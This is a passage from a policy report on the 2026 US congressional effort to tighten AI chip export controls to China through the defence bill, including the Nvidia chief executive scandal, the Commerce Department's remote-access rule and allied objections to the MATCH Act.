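In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

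A senior European official said that the White House had answered complaints by describing the bill as Congress's own initiative, 葉 reported. ChinaTalk considered that answer somewhat useful in dealing with Beijing, because American negotiators can't trade away a control they have no power to lift. That response left the Dutch to appeal to Congress directly, and in early December their parliament wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

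## The 2027 defence bill and the Nvidia scandal

In mid-July 2026, it became known in Washington that the Senate's "manager's amendment" to the defence bill would include the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. A manager's amendment is the package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble before the full chamber debates it, and they usually leave out anything that a powerful colleague strongly opposes. The MATCH Act had been part of the Senate's plans for nearly five months when the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress in early December.

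The year before, the Senate had adopted Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act in a package of amendments, but negotiators dropped it in December after the White House lobbied against it. Nvidia and AMD tried to have the 2026 provisions removed too. But in November Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and by 3 December the last senator needed to approve the three bills had done so.

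### What "secured" meant in July

On 14 July Banks announced prematurely that he had secured his bill's inclusion in the Senate defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The same day, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran, according to a news report that his staff reposted (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The three chip bills were therefore in a proposed amendment to a bill the Senate had not yet passed.

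This mattered less than it might seem, because House and Senate negotiators settle the final text. In both 2025 and 2026, the chip measures depended mainly on House leaders, a few committee chairs and the White House.

As of mid-July, the administration had not publicly said what it thought of the three bills. Chow reported that the Chinese embassy's spokesman called the defence bill a domestic American matter but rejected the insertion of "negative content about China".

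### The August letter

On 27 August three conservative organisations asked House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep the three bills in the final text. Chris Griswold signed for American Compass, Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation and Steve Chartan for Heritage Action. White House officials had lobbied Scalise against the GAIN AI Act the previous November, so the groups had good reason to write to the House.

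The signatories began with the value of computing power to the economy, intelligence agencies and weapons makers. They quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on denying adversaries access to it, then listed the gaps they wanted Congress to close. They wrote that the Chinese army was still seeking American chips, and that differences between American and allied rules let China buy chipmaking tools. They added that legal chip sales to China were worsening shortages for American and allied buyers, while smugglers supplied the chips that China couldn't buy legally.

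They were careful about the president, describing the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to "codify existing restrictions" and complaining about legal sales without mentioning that Trump had approved them. American Compass wants a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet Griswold signed a letter supporting a package that would still let BIS license the H200.

Their most specific evidence was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The letter on the Foundation for American Innovation website cited recent reporting indicating that Moonshot had trained it on restricted Blackwell chips, "at least partly on Chinese soil". The location matters because any Blackwells in China must have got there without a licence, whereas Chinese labs could generally rent them abroad legally at the time. If the reporting is right, Kimi K3 strengthens the case for the Chip Security Act.

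No safety group signed the letter. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported that the group had already endorsed all three bills in July. Carson argued that American leadership in AI was at risk if competitors such as China could get the best American chips and chipmaking equipment. Either side could have signed the other's text. Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass had written to Senate leaders together in September 2025, so the two sides probably issued separate statements for tactical reasons, not because they disagreed. In January, pro-Trump influencers had attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act as a plot by Democrats and "Never Trumpers". A letter from three groups on the right was harder to attack that way, and its signatories invoked "the wider conservative coalition".

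### Nvidia and AMD turn to the administration

*Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026), the first report of the letter, noted that the White House and the tech industry opposed the bills. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. The strategy made sense because Nvidia had failed to stop the bills in committee, but a year earlier a few weeks of White House phone calls had been enough to defeat a measure the Senate had passed.

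Trump was also meeting Xi Jinping in September. The administration had included the H20 in a trade deal in 2025, so supporters of the controls had reason to fear a repeat. Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the meeting on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

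### Huang's resignation and return

In early November news outlets reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company where Nvidia had found far fewer of its chips than the company had reportedly imported. Huang acknowledged the relationship, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected the woman, who has since left Megaspeed, of spying for China, and the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China.

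Huang resigned around 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company. He returned 11 days later, after Trump had vouched for him, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

The affair changed the politics mainly because lawmakers could now describe Huang's access to the president, which had been Nvidia's greatest advantage, as a security problem. Huang had met Trump shortly before the H20 reversal in July 2025, and the two had agreed on the 15% payment in August. On 10 November lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to tighten China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Some of them had already been pushing for such laws, so their prediction is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what happened over the next three weeks.

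| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department has released a rule on remote access to chips |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Brian Mast publishes the H200 licensing records |
| 20 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says no further limits on older chips are needed |
| About 23 November | Huang returns as chief executive |
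| 30 November | Nvidia announces tracking requirements for some foreign customers |
| 1 December | Two House committees interview Huang |
| 3 December | Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee; its chairman approves the three bills |

The affair also shifted power within the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had licensed the H200 sales, came under heavy scrutiny. Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Commerce issued the remote-access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. By the end of the month Commerce had also restricted seven Asian companies, Nash reported, and federal investigators were examining whether anyone had illegally rerouted chips.

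In 2025 Bessent had called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip", so he was not a long-standing supporter of strict chip controls. His complaint was about Megaspeed, and he still defended selling older chips to China.

### Renting chips in another country

Megaspeed used advanced chips to provide computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. This remote access differs from smuggling because the chips never move. A Beijing lab that can't buy Blackwell chips, for example, could rent several thousand of them in a foreign data centre, send its training data and code over the internet, and download the finished model weights. The chips would pass a location check because they would be where the buyer said they would be.

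Export controls did not handle overseas chip rental well, because BIS mainly regulated where a chip went and who would own it. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia, but generally not to rent them from a Malaysian company. The diffusion rule would have limited Chinese companies' training on chips abroad, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

The rule of 19 November closed much of this gap by requiring a licence when a seller knows that a data centre will give Chinese customers computing power with a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million.

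For example, a Japanese cloud company might order 5,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, rated at about 60,000 TPP each. If the seller knows that a Beijing lab will use 1,000 of them, the lab's share is 60 million TPP, five times the threshold. The seller must then apply for a licence, and BIS judges the application case by case. If the lab will use only 150 chips, its share is 9 million TPP and the seller needs no licence, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers bring the total above the threshold. The rule exempts the lab's use if it wants the chips to recommend videos to its users. The 90-day grace period for data centres that already serve such customers runs to about mid-February 2027.

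The threshold is low enough to prevent serious training. At 40% of their top speed, chips with a combined TPP of 12 million would take more than ten years to do the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that BIS used in 2025 to define the most advanced models. If BIS doesn't add the shares together, a lab could spread its work over many data centres and stay under the threshold in each. But it would need more than 60 data centres to match a cluster of 50,000 H100s, and training works badly when the chips are that far apart. A lab could still fine-tune smaller models under the threshold and run finished ones for a modest number of users.

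The licence test depends on what the seller knows. American export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the test by refusing to ask. However, the chipmaker sells to a server company, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to customers who may hide their identity behind a subsidiary or an intermediary. The company that needed the licence may be three steps away from a Beijing lab using the chips, and may not know about it. The case-by-case standard is a second weakness, because BIS adopted the same standard for the H200 in January 2026 and had approved almost 880,000 chips by 11 May.

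Chinese technology companies were preparing for damage to their AI plans, the Associated Press reported in an article on ABC News. Losing access to rented chips could seriously hurt labs that train their best models abroad. Beijing can partly replace those chips by allowing more H200 imports, but H200s are a generation older.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal, but the idea predated the scandal. Banks's July text would have required Commerce to certify to Congress, before licensing weaker chips to China, that the sale would not help unauthorised users access them remotely. It also prohibited blanket approvals, so each sale would have needed its own licence.

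### Whether the rule was enough

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the administration had curtailed remote access. He was talking about older chips such as the H200, so he did not directly oppose a ban on selling Blackwells. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would also require officials to notify Congress and wait before licensing an H200, a requirement that was unnecessary in Bessent's view.

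Three days later the American Enterprise Institute published a sharp reply to this kind of reassurance. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argued that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Derek Scissors had told Congress in 2023 that it should legislate because executive orders don't last, and the new article also looked to Congress. A week earlier the institute had published *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*, whose title sums up the case against keeping China dependent on American chips.

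Scissors's point about durability is stronger than it was in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule before ever enforcing it, and reversed its own H20 ban after three months. The November rule rests on the same powers, so an administration that wanted a better relationship with Beijing could drop it as quickly. The remote-access provisions now in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supports, would be much harder to undo. (Rich McCormick, who voted against the House bill in committee, is a Georgia congressman.)

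### Nvidia changes its position

In May 2025 Huang denied that there was any evidence of chip diversion. According to Faisal, he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Warren accused him of having lied about how much he knew.

Nvidia had announced expanded programmes on export controls and national security three days earlier, just as Huang was about to face Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The company will require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors so that the US government can audit their locations.

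This undercuts the Semiconductor Industry Association's claim in March that tracking mandates might be infeasible. Nvidia would be unlikely to impose a technology on its customers if it thought the technology was unworkable.

However, Fleet Intelligence falls short of what the Chip Security Act would require. Nvidia's mandate covers only neoclouds, while the bill covers advanced chips exported to any buyer. A smuggler can leave the software uninstalled, and someone then has to notice that the chips aren't reporting and follow up. Nvidia can also drop or relax its requirement at any time. The software does little about remote access, since chips rented remotely stay in their approved location.

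Huang also told the senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks, whose GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority, reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Banks added that Huang had called the bill harmful to the United States, which Huang had told reporters at the Capitol a year earlier. Huang replied that he didn't remember saying so and didn't know the details of the bill.

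Nvidia is supporting a principle, and a ban on Blackwell sales would not reduce its current revenue. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, has stopped shipping H200s there, and never had permission to sell Blackwells. A law would close off future sales, though, and Nvidia had been lobbying against the provisions only two months earlier.

### Scott's approval on 3 December

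As chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, could have kept the provisions out. He first signalled support for the bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and approved them shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Al-Eqtisadiah, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the negotiators had made only minor changes.

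The best-documented change is to the MATCH Act. The tougher versions would have required officials to refuse companies such as ASML permission to service restricted machines in China. The negotiated text would instead require the companies to get an American licence, which is close to what the House committee had approved. Allies would get 150 days to align their rules, as the Senate wanted, rather than the House committee's 240. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and, according to Faisal, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That is a gain for Mast, the bill's House sponsor, because Banks's April bill had no special procedure for blocking a sale. Whether Congress could use the 30-day window in practice will not be clear until the final text is available.

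Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December 2025, the same day Bloomberg reported that the GAIN AI Act was out of the defence bill.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Passed it in an amendment package | Put them in a proposed amendment; no floor vote by mid-October |
| House | Passed its defence bill without it | Foreign Affairs Committee approved each bill separately |
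| White House | Lobbied lawmakers against it in November | Bessent called further limits on older chips unnecessary; no reported drive to remove the bills |
| Nvidia | Denied that there was a shortage | Announced its own tracking requirement |
| Position on 3 December | Out | Approved for the final text |

The difference in the White House row probably matters most. Al-Eqtisadiah noted that the White House or other parts of the administration usually press for final changes at this stage, but neither it nor Faisal reported an attempt to do so. The White House had told European officials that the MATCH Act was Congress's own initiative. Trump has repeatedly said China should not have Blackwells or the newer Vera Rubin chips, so opposing a ban on selling them would be awkward for him.

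Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war. This would explain why the White House fought the GAIN AI Act before the final text existed.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chip exports. That is speculation, and Huang had already been back for more than a week. The estimate appeared on the day Scott gave his approval, so it may not have accounted for the approval.

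As of 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the text, which the negotiators expected to release within days. The bills could still fail for reasons unrelated to chips, such as the Democrats' objections to the Iran war. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they lapse and have to be reintroduced. A headline on Faisal's site on 4 December reported a Senate vote to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear at a 17 December hearing about Nvidia chips in China.
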